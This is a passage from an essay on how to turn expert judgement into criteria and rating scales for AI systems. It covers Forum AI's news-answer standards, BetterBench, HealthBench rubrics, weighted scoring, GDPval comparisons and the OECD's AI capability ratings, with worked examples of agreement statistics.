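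| "One valve had three different names." | Inconsistent term | Terminology: share of listed terms translated the same approved way throughout |
| "It just sounds like a machine." | Unclear complaint | None until the translator can point to the words |

The first two codes can share a criterion because a rater finds both faults by the same comparison with the source, but they should stay separate if experts consider one much more serious. Woolsey had to restart her own sorting because her first categories were not rich or distinct enough. She then added notes on what led up to each incident and what came of it, some of which did not help. She calls sorting the most difficult and frustrating part of the method and admits it is unavoidably subjective.

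Raters who didn't help write the draft list should then test it on new output. If two raters apply a criterion differently, its wording may be unclear. If experts reject a text that meets every criterion, the list is missing something. The raters should also look for the easiest way to satisfy each criterion. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an article on defining tests of AI progress, gives the example of a milestone defined as the first published work of fiction by a machine. A simple program called Racter met that definition in 1984 with a book of near-nonsense that would probably never have found a publisher if a person had written it.

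Under Flanagan's stopping rule, an organiser counts incidents rather than people and stops when another 100 incidents add only two or three new kinds of behaviour. The total can range from 100 to several thousand incidents. Woolsey planned to interview 40 women and 40 men about friendship but stopped after 35 of each, and 25 people were enough for another of her studies.

Twelve experts who describe five incidents each produce only 60 incidents, too few to apply the rule. If one expert in ten would mention a certain fault, there is a 28% chance that none of the 12 will mention it (0.9 to the power of 12). It would take 29 interviews to bring this below 5%. Sending the draft list to a wider group and asking what is missing takes much less work than 17 more interviews. It also helps when the panel's background is too narrow, which the rule can't detect. For example, twelve news translators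 may soon start repeating one another without ever mentioning that a subtitle has to fit on the screen.

### Forum AI's standards for news answers

The company Forum AI has used this approach to judge how AI models answer questions about the news. Goldfarb and colleagues report several hundred hours of interviews across different fields, using a procedure they adapted from cognitive task analysis. Interviewers showed senior experts AI-generated answers and asked what they had noticed, what they were comparing the answers with and what would have changed their minds. The experts tended to decide first what kind of answer the question called for, then look at how the model handled the question's assumptions, then check for field-specific marks of quality, and only then judge the answer as a whole.

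A small group of the company's own experts turned the transcripts into draft standards, each with a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons. They revised the drafts on concrete examples until outside experts could apply them consistently. A largely separate group of experts then rated answers using the standards. Once the rating procedure was final, the company stopped changing the standards and built automated judges, which are AI systems that apply the standards to new answers and could still be revised.

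To rate source quality, a rater sorts each cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly or journalistic, and marks whether a state controls the outlet. To rate neutrality, a rater first classifies the question and then follows the rules for that kind of question. For example, if a user asks a model to argue one side, the model fails if it refuses.

Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement between experts with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They compared the judges with the experts' final labels using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge applies a label wrongly or misses a case. The figures below come from test items not used to develop the judges.

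| What the experts judged | Items | Alpha, with 95% interval | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source | About 150 | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.81 |
| State control of the outlet | About 150 | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) | 0.97 |
| Neutrality of the answer | About 160 | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) | 0.86 |
| Direction of any political lean | About 100 | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) | 0.79 |

The company had set 0.67 as the lowest acceptable alpha. Three of the four results meet this threshold, but only the first has an interval entirely above it. F1 and alpha are different measures, so an F1 of 0.97 beside an alpha of 0.69 doesn't mean the judge is more reliable than the experts.

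Each alpha is based on just two experts, whose disagreements a senior expert settled afterwards. The intervals account for the choice of test items but not the choice of experts, so the true uncertainty is larger. All five authors are affiliated with Forum AI, which gives them an interest in the result. The company keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. This is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from repeating the test.

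To show that the experts' contribution was necessary, the study also compared Forum AI's judge with two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which each wrote a source-quality standard without expert help. On detecting bad sources, the judge reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.79 with the experts, compared with 0.30 for Codex and 0.03 for Claude Code. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the company had repeatedly adjusted its judge to match expert labels, while the two agents never saw any labels and had only one round of revision. Some of the gain may therefore come from the labelled examples rather than the interviews. Even with this help, the judge's scores for an answer's overall sourcing had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

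### BetterBench

Less structured interviews can also produce criteria. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) presents 46 criteria for judging AI benchmarks. They draw on unstructured interviews with more than 20 policymakers, AI researchers, model users and developers of models and benchmarks, and on published work, including work on benchmarking in other fields. The criteria include whether domain experts helped design the benchmark and whether its developers provide a script that reproduces their results.

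Three of the authors first scored the same benchmark separately and rewrote the scoring guidelines wherever they had understood them differently. At least two authors then reviewed each of 24 benchmarks and had to agree on every final score. They gave 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it and 0 otherwise. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, had the lowest average score, 5.5, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks had no repeated runs of the same model or any measure of statistical uncertainty.

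The results were useful to benchmark developers because many of the faults are easy to fix. But the authors scored only criteria that they and the interviewees agreed on and that an outsider could check, which limits what the scores mean. Probably the most important question about a benchmark is whether it measures the ability it claims to, but this isn't among the 46 criteria because answering it would take detailed work by specialists in each subject. A benchmark can get full marks for describing how its tasks relate to an ability even if the description is wrong.

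This may happen in any project that keeps only the criteria everyone accepts and anyone can check. Organisers should at least publish the criteria they dropped and why, as Reuel and colleagues did.

### Criteria written by physicians

For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation about health instead of one list for all of them. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, from 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for content an answer should avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied the criteria to Google's AI-written search summaries, found a median of 12 criteria per question, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

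An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. Suppose sending a patient to hospital earns 10 points, asking how long the pain has lasted earns 5, and recommending a dangerous dose loses 8. An answer that sends the patient to hospital but also recommends the dose scores (10 − 8)/15, or 13%.

The physicians' agreement was moderate. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 physicians decided whether an answer met one of 34 criteria that recur across conversations. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they agreed in 77.5% of cases. Because the physicians said "met" 77% of the time, two people answering at random in that proportion would agree in about 65% of cases. The physicians' agreement was therefore a little over a third of the way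 from chance to perfect agreement.

By the same rough measure, Forum AI's pairs of experts got between 65% and 83% of the way. This doesn't show that Forum AI wrote better criteria, because the subjects differ and it is easier to get two people than 186 to apply a standard the same way.

Most of the variation in physicians' judgements depended on the particular case or on chance. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% and differences between individual physicians for only 2.4%, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians can't explain the disagreement. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about the ones in between. Rewriting the criteria would therefore probably reduce disagreement only a little.

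Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba built a similar benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. In a pilot, they found that too few criteria missed essential content, while too many spread the score over minor details. Most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria, so they fixed the number at 30.

They also checked the criteria against human work, which is worth copying. Physicians wrote answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians marked them. The answers met an average of only 10.2 of the 30 criteria. Perhaps the physicians wrote briefly, or perhaps the criteria describe an ideal answer that no doctor would give in practice. Either way, a system could beat the physicians by writing more. An organiser who gets a result like this should ask the experts which criteria are essential and score those separately.

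### Weighting the criteria

An overall score depends on how much each criterion counts. Reuel and colleagues weighted all their criteria equally and acknowledged that a developer could raise a benchmark's score by meeting the easy ones. HealthBench's points can reflect differences in importance, but *GAPS* (2025), a rival medical benchmark, objects that nobody has explained why one criterion gets more points than another. GAPS generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, which makes the reasons easier to trace but only works in fields that have such guidelines.

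Technology forecasters faced the same problem with machines. In a study for the US National Science Foundation, Munson and Gordon (1981), in *A proposed convention for measuring the state of the art of products or processes*, looked for a formula that would lead analysts working independently to similar conclusions about a technology. They chose a weighted sum:

SOA = K₁(P₁/P′₁) + K₂(P₂/P′₂) + … + Kₙ(Pₙ/P′ₙ)

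SOA stands for the state of the art. Each P is the technology's performance in one respect, P′ is a fixed reference value for the same thing, and K is the weight. Dividing by the reference value turns measurements in different units into ratios that can be added. If 72% of a translation system's sentences keep the meaning of the source and the reference is a professional translator's 80%, the ratio is 0.9. Each measure has to rise as performance improves, so a count of errors would need to be converted into something like the share of sentences without errors.

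Suppose system A has ratios of 0.9 for meaning, 0.6 for terminology and 0.5 for style, while system B has 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. A legal translator might weight the three criteria 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an advertising translator might reverse those weights.

| | Legal weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Advertising weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73 | 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.25 = 0.61 |
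| System B | 0.35 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.71 | 0.14 + 0.18 + 0.45 = 0.77 |

The ranking reverses even though both translators accept every ratio. The systems are equal on terminology, so only the weights for meaning and style affect the order. A wins only if meaning counts more than twice as much as style. This threshold is more useful to a reader than either total, and an organiser can work it out before asking anyone for exact weights. It's probably easier for an expert to say whether meaning matters more than twice as much as style than to choose between 0.45 and 0.5.

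A weighted sum also lets strengths make up for any weakness. With the legal weights, a system that got every meaning wrong but matched the reference on terminology and style would still score 0.5. If experts say that a fault makes the work unusable, the organiser should require a minimum score on that criterion, regardless of the system's other scores.

The reference values have to stay the same from one round to the next, because raising one lowers every later ratio and can make progress look like decline. Munson and Gordon applied their index to computers and antibiotics, and discussed several ways of choosing weights. One statistical method assumes that the state of the art follows an S-shaped curve over time, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and calculates the weights that fit this assumption. This avoids arguments between experts, but an index built that way can't be used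 as evidence that progress followed an S-curve. The weights also reflect how the technology developed, which may have little to do with what its users need.

### When the criteria change

Experts often change their criteria once they start looking at output. Reuel and colleagues clarified their guidelines after scoring a single benchmark, and Forum AI's standards were repeatedly revised using examples. A sceptic could conclude that the experts had no settled standard to begin with and are fitting their criteria to whatever output they see.

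Experts may well change their criteria after seeing a system's output, but this does little harm while the list is still a draft, and seeing real output is the best way to find out what the list lacks. Changes during the rating itself are harmful because they make earlier and later scores hard to compare. Suppose translators rate a 2020 system's output at 7 error points per segment and then start counting unsuitable tone as an error. If the current system would have scored 4 under the old rule and its tone errors add 1, it now scores 5, and the measured improvement shrinks from 3 points to 2. The organiser should therefore develop the criteria on one set of texts, fix them, and collect the ratings on another. If raters later notice a fault that the list doesn't cover, they can record it separately, and the organiser can add it in the next round after having the older output rated for it too.

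Experts may also change their criteria because machines have met them. Second Thoughts describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence and a program passes it. People then see how the program works and decide that the test never required intelligence. They decided this about chess once they understood that a computer could play it by searching through possible moves. If experts raise the standard each time a system reaches it, their ratings will never show progress.

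Experts are sometimes right to change their minds about a criterion. When GPT-4 was a leading model, Second Thoughts pointed out that it could pass the bar exam but lacked the memory and reliable reasoning needed to practise law. The exam had been a convenient substitute for the real work and turned out to be much easier for a machine. The sensible response is to add a criterion closer to the work and keep reporting results on the old one, so that readers can see that systems did improve on it, even if that wasn't enough.

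A criterion can become harder to meet without anyone rewording it. Second Thoughts considered measuring AI by the share of open requests for changes to public software that it could handle. If AI can handle 300 of 1,000 requests, it scores 30%. Once it has handled them, 700 remain and its score falls to zero, although the system is as good as before. A fixed set of saved tasks, like the ten passages in the translation interview, avoids this. Such a set is harder to arrange when the judges run a software project, because their standards and their project keep changing.

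### Disagreements about values

Experts may agree about everything in a text and still want different things from it, as a legal translator and an advertising translator do. More interviews wouldn't resolve the difference. On this view, a list of criteria is just the preferences of whoever was on the panel.

Some apparent differences in values are differences in information. In HealthBench, a separate group of physicians had labelled many of the conversations by the source of any uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas found disagreement in 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the wording was unclear. The rate was 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. Giving the raters fuller cases should therefore settle some disputes. But these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and uncertainty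 about medicine isn't the same as a difference in values.

Forum AI faced differences in values more directly when it defined neutrality. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that reasonable experts sometimes disagree deeply, and they don't claim that their definition is the best one. When experts disagree in this way, they ask a larger group and, if that group can't agree either, take a majority vote. They had a practical reason to do this, since an automated judge needs a single answer to learn from. They recognise that a majority vote hides real disagreement and plan to mark contested cases in future work.

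A panel that rates systems for human readers doesn't need to force a decision. The organiser can check separately whether the experts agree on the ratings and on the weights. If they disagree only on the weights, it's better to publish a result for each group than to average the weights. Averaging the two translators' weights gives 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, and system B wins by 0.74 to 0.67. A law firm that relied on this average would choose the system that its own translators consider worse.

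## Building the rating scale and specifying the system to be rated

After choosing the criteria, the organiser has to decide what form the experts' answers will take. For example, a translator rating a machine translation system could match a translation to a written description, predict which sentences the system would get right, estimate how close the system comes to a human translator, or choose the better of two translations. These tasks require different judgements, and the organiser usually can't convert the answers from one form to another afterwards.

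| Form of question | Example | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels with anchors | "Which of these five descriptions fits this translation best?" | The answer says how good the work is | Someone has to write and test the descriptions |
| Item-by-item judgement | "Would this system translate this clause correctly?" | It works with existing tests and shows where a system fails | People are poor at estimating how hard a question is |
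| Percentage of the way to human level | "If 0% is no ability and 100% is a professional translator, where is this system?" | One quick answer covers a whole field | Each expert chooses their own zero and their own human |
| Choice between two outputs | "Which of these would you rather send to the client?" | Experts find it easy and tend to agree more | Both outputs may be unusable |

### Levels with anchors

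If only the ends of a scale have labels, one translator's 3 may be another's 4. Smith and Kendall published a way to fix the points in between in *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963). They asked head nurses to name the qualities that matter in nursing and write examples of good, average and poor behaviour for each. Other nurses then assigned each example to a quality without seeing which one it was written for, much as one might check a translation by translating it back. Smith and Kendall dropped any example that the nurses assigned to different qualities. Other judges placed the remaining examples on a numbered scale, and only those they put at about the same point became anchors.

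Suppose five translators place examples of machine translation errors on a scale from 1 to 5. They place "drops the word 'not' from a safety warning" at 1, 1, 1, 2 and 1, so it can mark the bottom of the scale. They place "uses three names for the same valve" at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is too much disagreement for it to mark any point. The disagreement is still worth asking about, since some may have been thinking of a repair manual and others of a brochure.

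A finished scale for the meaning of a translated contract might look like this:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | A lawyer could use the translation unchanged |
| 4 | Every duty, permission and prohibition is clear and correct, but a lawyer would reword some clauses |
| 3 | No duty, permission or prohibition has changed, but at least one is open to two readings |
| 2 | At least one duty, permission or prohibition has changed |
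| 1 | The reader can't tell what the parties have agreed |

The organiser also needs a rule for rating work that fits two descriptions. A translation that is perfectly worded except for one changed duty belongs at level 2 if experts rate it by its most serious fault, but an expert who rates by general impression might give it a 4.

Most of the anchors should describe the range of performance that the systems fall in. For example, the crowd workers who gave ten translations almost the same score needed two or three descriptions that separated good translations from very good ones, and a description of nonsense did not help them.

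### Item-by-item judgement

Examiners often have to set a pass mark before anyone has taken the exam. In the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971, judges imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimate the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. The sum of the probabilities is the pass mark. If a judge's estimates for five questions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the pass mark is 3.1 out of 5.

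If the judges imagine an AI system instead of a borderline candidate, the same sum gives the system's expected score. The OECD's panels judged AI question by question in a similar way, but at first they could answer only Yes, Maybe or No. Limiting the answers like this can distort the total considerably. An expert who gives a system a 60% chance on each of ten questions expects it to get six right. If she has to choose between yes and no, she will probably say yes ten times, and the organiser will record a perfect score.

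Probabilities help only if people can estimate them. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on each question of a science test. The teachers' predictions were better for the whole class than for borderline pupils, but not very accurate for either. An AI researcher predicting how a system would do on a school test usually has less evidence than these teachers had. The researcher's sense of which questions are hard is also based on what people find hard, and a system may fail a question that every pupil gets right.

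The task becomes much easier once the system has produced an answer. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts judged whether finished work passed or failed each criterion. The criteria were factual checks, such as whether a calculated value was within a stated tolerance or a required field was present. The experts were almost unanimous, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.996, where 1 is perfect agreement, as with the alpha used for Forum AI's experts.

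Experts do not always agree this well on pass-or-fail questions. Four experts judged 190 items for *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models plan operations, and their kappa was only 0.42. They split two against two on 26 items. Some of the disagreement came from negative items, on which a "pass" meant that the plan contained a given mistake. The experts agreed less on these than on positive items, and thirteen items were worded the wrong way round. An organiser can avoid this confusion by asking a yes-or-no question, "Does the plan contain this mistake?"

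### Percentage of the way to human level

An expert can answer a percentage question in a minute, even for a field that has no tests. The economist Robin Hanson has asked AI researchers such a question about past progress in their subfields. But experts who agree about the facts can still give different percentages if they are measuring different things.

Suppose an early translation system made 15 error points per segment, the current one makes 5 and a professional makes 3. The current system has closed 10 of the 12 points between the early system and the professional, or 83% of the gap. Now suppose the share of segments without a major error was 20% for the early system and is 60% for the current one and 90% for the professional. By this measure, the current system has closed 40 of 70 percentage points, or 57% of the gap. Two experts who answer 83% and 57% may therefore agree about the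 system but be using different measures.

The organiser can reduce this problem by stating in the question the measure, the starting point and the kind of human. An expert who has all three might as well rate the system on that measure directly, so the percentage form makes most sense for a quick first look across many fields.

### Choice between two outputs

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to say how good either one is. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged three kinds of paintings, both by scoring them and by choosing between pairs. They judged overall impression and four specific qualities, giving 15 combinations of painting type and criterion. In at least 14 of these, the experts agreed more closely about the order of the paintings when they chose between pairs. The advantage was largest for overall impression and smallest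 for colour, so comparison seems to help most when a criterion is vague.

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval applies this to professional work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including law and nursing. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation graded the work on the 220 tasks OpenAI published. Each grader read the request and its files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained the ranking in writing. One piece came from a human professional, and the benchmark's main result is how often an AI system's work beats or equals it. Claude Opus 4.1, the best system in the 2025 study, did so 47.6% of the time.

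The graders' 70.8% agreement rate is an average over pairs of graders. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a pair as 1 if both graders made the same choice, 0.5 if only one of them called a tie and 0 if they chose opposite sides. For example, if six pairs out of ten make the same choice, two include a single tie and two choose opposite sides, the agreement rate is 70%, although only 60% of pairs made the same choice.

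Chance alone would produce much of this agreement. Suppose graders prefer the system 40% of the time, prefer the human 50% of the time and call a tie 10% of the time. Two people choosing at random in these proportions would score 51%, so 70.8% is about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The graders agreed most about weaker systems, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. Chance probably explains part of that higher agreement too. If the human wins 85% of the time, the system wins 10% and the rest are ties, random choices would score 78%.

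The comparison was also only partly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok, so a grader who favoured one model could have recognised its work. Rewriting everything in one style would have prevented this but also removed part of what the graders were judging.

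Comparing outputs is slow when the work is long. The researchers took three outputs from each system for each task and had three people grade each output, or 1,980 comparisons per system. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one system took roughly as long as a full-time employee works in a year. OpenAI therefore also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time. It did worse on the work of capable OpenAI models, perhaps because it is an OpenAI model and such models often favour their own answers.

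*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, used AI judges for its GDPval comparisons. Three of them made the same choice in 72.3% to 77.2% of cases, depending on the pair. This measure is stricter than OpenAI's because it gives no credit for partial agreement, so the AI judges agreed with one another more than the professionals did. They could still share a bias, like the crowd workers who all missed the same faults in translations.

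A win rate also doesn't measure how much better one output is than the other. A system that is slightly better than the human on every task wins 100% of the time, while one that is far better on half the tasks and slightly worse on the other half wins 50%. And one of two outputs is usually better even if both are useless. A simple remedy is to ask the expert, after each choice, whether they would accept the better output as finished work.

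### What a rating of 75% means

The OECD's panels show how much the answer format matters. In its 2016 pilot, experts chose Yes, Maybe or No to say whether AI could answer each test question. The discussion afterwards revealed that some had used Maybe to mean they didn't know and others to mean a hesitant Yes. OECD staff could not tell the two apart in the data.

The next panel therefore answered a different question, "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out this task?" The experts could choose 0% (a definite no), 25%, 50% ("Maybe"), 75%, 100% (a definite yes) or "Don't know". According to Baret and colleagues, a meeting of computer scientists and survey specialists had endorsed using a single scale to record both the experts' view of AI and their confidence in that view. Asking for only one answer per question also avoided lengthening an already long survey.

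Combining the two creates a new ambiguity. Strictly read, the question is only about confidence, but an expert who is certain that a system can do most of a task and never all of it has no obvious place on the scale. Some will choose 0% and others 75%. AI systems also give different answers when run again, so 75% could mean that the system succeeds three times out of four. If an expert gives 75% to each of 20 questions, these readings lead to very different results:

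| What the expert means by 75% | Questions the system would answer completely |
|---|---|
| It does most of each task but never finishes one | 0 |
| It succeeds in three attempts out of four | About 15 |
| It can probably read tables, and every question has a table | All 20 if it can, none if it can't |

The average rating is 75% in every case. In the last case, 15 is a reasonable expected value but an almost impossible result, because all 20 answers depend on the same unknown fact.

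Confidence ratings are easily mistaken for performance ratings, even in the OECD's own presentation. One OECD figure is titled "AI and robotics performance on entire task", but it plots the average answer to the confidence question. Elsewhere the OECD acknowledges that such averages aren't comparable with human test scores. To compare its newer results with the pilot, it counted 75% and 100% as Yes and 0% and 25% as No, which removed the distinction between hesitant and certain answers.

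The ambiguity matters most for measuring progress. Suppose an expert gives a system 50% because nobody has tested it, then reads a paper showing that it can do the task and gives it 100%. The rating doubles although the system hasn't changed. If the organiser had asked about capability and confidence separately, they would see that the expert had only become more certain.

A clearer set of questions for each task would be:

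- If this system tried the task ten times, how many answers would be completely correct?
- When it fails, how much of the work is usually right: almost none, less than half, more than half, or all but a detail?
- How sure are you of these answers: guessing, fairly sure or very sure?

Asking all three about each of the pilot's 113 test questions would lengthen the survey to 339 answers. The OECD tried an extra question about which parts of a task AI could do if it couldn't do the whole task, but few experts answered it and the team dropped it. That question required a written answer, which takes more effort than ticking a box. To save time, the organiser can ask how much of the work is right only when the expert expects frequent failures, and ask about confidence once for each group of similar tasks.

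If there is room for only one question, the safest is probably "What is the chance that the system's first answer would be completely correct?" The expert's answer still combines the system's unreliability with the expert's own uncertainty, but partly finished work clearly counts as incorrect, and adding up the answers across tasks gives an expected score.

### Defining "current AI"

Two translators asked about "current AI" can give different ratings that are both accurate, because they may have different systems in mind. One may be thinking of a free chatbot and the other of a paid system with access to the firm's glossary.

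A model's name doesn't fully specify the system to be rated, because the prompt and tools can differ. In the GDPval study, Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including by viewing its documents as images. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared completely. The researchers also gave the models different tools. They ran Claude through its ordinary user interface so that it could use a new feature for creating files, and they gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code.

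An organiser should state the system's version, date, settings and tools, how many attempts it gets, and whether a person may correct it along the way. The instruction might read, "Judge the first answer, before anyone edits it, from System A as released on 1 September 2026, at its default settings, with the firm's glossary but no web search." If the next panel is to rate "the best system available", the organiser should choose that system first and tell every panel member which one it is.

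### How the OECD changed its instructions

The OECD had a harder problem because nobody had built an AI system for its tests when it began. The experts had to imagine adapting existing techniques, and unless they all imagined about the same amount of work, their ratings would reflect different assumptions about budgets and engineering.

| Study | What experts had to imagine | Reason for the wording |
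|---|---|---|
| 2016 pilot and 2021 repeat, adult skills test | Up to a year of development, costing up to USD 1 million, with existing techniques | To set a common limit on how much adaptation counts as "current" |
| 2022 numeracy repeat and PISA science | One integrated system for the whole test, with a budget like that of a major commercial project | Experts thought USD 1 million too little, and some had imagined separate systems for different questions |
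| 2022 occupational tasks | Any amount of development with established techniques | The budget limit had proved unrealistic |

The OECD had already asked experts to imagine a single system before 2022, but some still treated certain kinds of questions, such as those with tables, as separate problems that a specialised system could solve. Others imagined a system that could handle the whole test and similar questions outside it. Experts who thought of narrow problems generally gave higher ratings. This inconsistency was worst in numeracy, where the questions came in more formats.

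For the 2022 studies, the team wrote a document explaining what the test measures, what makes its questions difficult and how examiners score the answers, with nine or ten example questions. Baret and colleagues compare these to training data, because the examples showed the experts the range of problems the imagined system had to cover. Experts also had to describe how their system would work before rating it. This was a good addition because the organiser can use the descriptions to check whether two experts have rated the same thing. At the experts' suggestion, the team also let them assume small changes to the format of a question, since an AI system might, for instance, fail to click on an answer for reasons that have little to do with its numeracy.

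The time limit continued to cause confusion. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning understood which questions the system had to answer but not which date they were rating. According to the OECD, those who gave the highest ratings reasoned that a development project would succeed in less than a year. The one who gave the lowest ratings agreed that AI would probably succeed within a year, but he was rating the systems that already existed.

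Allowing any amount of development ended the dispute about money, but it probably made this problem worse. In a fast-moving field, what engineers could build with enough time and money may be far ahead of what anyone can use now, and estimating what they could build is close to forecasting. The OECD concluded that instructions should use shorter time frames. Many general-purpose systems can now attempt such a test without special preparation, so it is often better to ask about an existing system. If the panel also needs to judge what a development team could achieve, the organiser can ask that separately, with its own deadline.

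### The OECD AI Capability Indicators

In June 2025 the OECD published its AI Capability Indicators. Experts wrote nine scales, each for one area of human ability, and placed the best existing AI on them, instead of estimating AI's performance on individual test questions as before. Each scale has five levels with written descriptions. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers everything humans can do in that area.

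The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes five years of work with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists. In late 2024 another 25 researchers reviewed the result, some looking at the whole framework and others at the scales in their own field. The group used benchmarks, competitions and studies of particular systems where these existed, and otherwise relied on its own judgement. It finalised the ratings in November 2024. An OECD technical report includes a draft tenth scale, for consciousness, which is not in the published set.

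The levels below come from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*.

| Area | Level | Systems the experts had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o, only just at this level |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing program |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models |
| Vision | 3 | The best vision systems, a few of which can do some of level 4 |
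| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; social robots such as Sony's AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based programs for tasks such as planning deliveries |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

No single system reached all nine levels in the table. Language models were typically at level 2 for creativity, one level below AlphaZero, and the OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts them at level 1 for problem solving. The indicators therefore describe the best that AI could do in each area, whereas the 2022 panels had to imagine one system that could do everything on a test. Someone who reads the table as a description of a chatbot will overrate its creativity and problem solving.

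The language rating also depends on how strictly one applies the scale. Language models met most of the description of level 3, but they made up facts, struggled with careful analytical reasoning and couldn't learn as they went along. The *Overview* places a system at a level if it reliably has "most aspects" of that level's description, which puts language models at level 3. But in its chapter on method, the OECD says AI at a given level can reproduce "all aspects" of the ability up to that point, although a particular system may lack some. If every system had to meet the whole description, language models would be at level 2.

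A rating of level 3 out of 5 doesn't mean that AI is 60% of the way to human ability. The scales describe past achievements at the lower levels and unsolved problems at the upper ones, which the OECD says is why every area was rated 2 or 3. The distance from level 2 to level 3 in language may differ from the distance from level 3 to level 4, and from the distance from level 2 to level 3 in robotics.

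The experts were also inconsistent about hallucination, in which language models sometimes state invented facts with confidence. They put a solution at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but put AI's ability to evaluate its own knowledge critically at level 3 of the metacognition scale. Some scales also compare AI with average people, while others compare it with experts. The OECD acknowledges both inconsistencies and the lack of formal tests for social interaction and creativity, and calls the indicators a beta version.

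The OECD planned the first update for early 2026 and left newer reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, to the next edition. It also planned a monthly survey in which experts would respond to statements about AI capabilities that no public benchmark covers. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) uses the nine scales to estimate which occupations are closest to what AI can do, but its abstract gives no new levels. A quoted level should include its date, since the ratings from November 2024 miss a great deal of progress.

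### Technology readiness levels

A report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre instead rates AI technologies by how close they are to practical use. *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) adapts a scale that NASA developed for space technology. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles, and at level 9 the technology has been proven in real use. The report bases its ratings on examples of each technology, and a second edition in 2022 updated them and added more technologies.

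They distinguished narrow from general systems by rating each technology at several levels of generality. For household robots, a rater can score a machine that only vacuums floors separately from one that can tidy any home. Their charts plot readiness against generality and show high readiness mainly for narrow tasks. The OECD's numeracy panel could have done the same, giving one rating to a system specialised in questions with tables and another to a system that handles the whole test. This might have removed much of the experts' disagreement.

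Readiness levels are easier to check than the OECD's indicators, because an outsider can find out whether a product is on sale and working. But they measure quality only up to what practical use requires. Companies sold machine translation long before professional translators thought well of it, and a technology that reaches level 9 stays there no matter how much it improves.

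## Rating present systems: the OECD's literacy and numeracy study

In December 2021, the OECD asked 11 computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in a reading and arithmetic test for adults. The study followed up on the 2016 pilot, and the OECD published enough detail for others to check how it turned individual ratings into results. The ratings predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The experts often had in mind GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model.

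### The test and the procedure

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, known as PIAAC, had by then tested about 250,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 39 countries and economies. Its literacy test has 57 items, based on texts such as job advertisements, web pages and e-mails. The numeracy test has 56, many of which use tables, maps or pictures. The OECD sorts the items into difficulty levels, from below Level 1 to Level 5, and places people on the same scale. An adult in the middle of Level 2 gets about two thirds of the Level 2 items right, a larger share of the easier items and a smaller share of the harder ones. The shared scale let the OECD compare the panel's estimate for AI with people's results.

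Six of the experts had taken part in the pilot, and the other five joined mostly on the first panel's recommendation. The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* lists most of them as working on language or reasoning, and none as working on mathematical reasoning.

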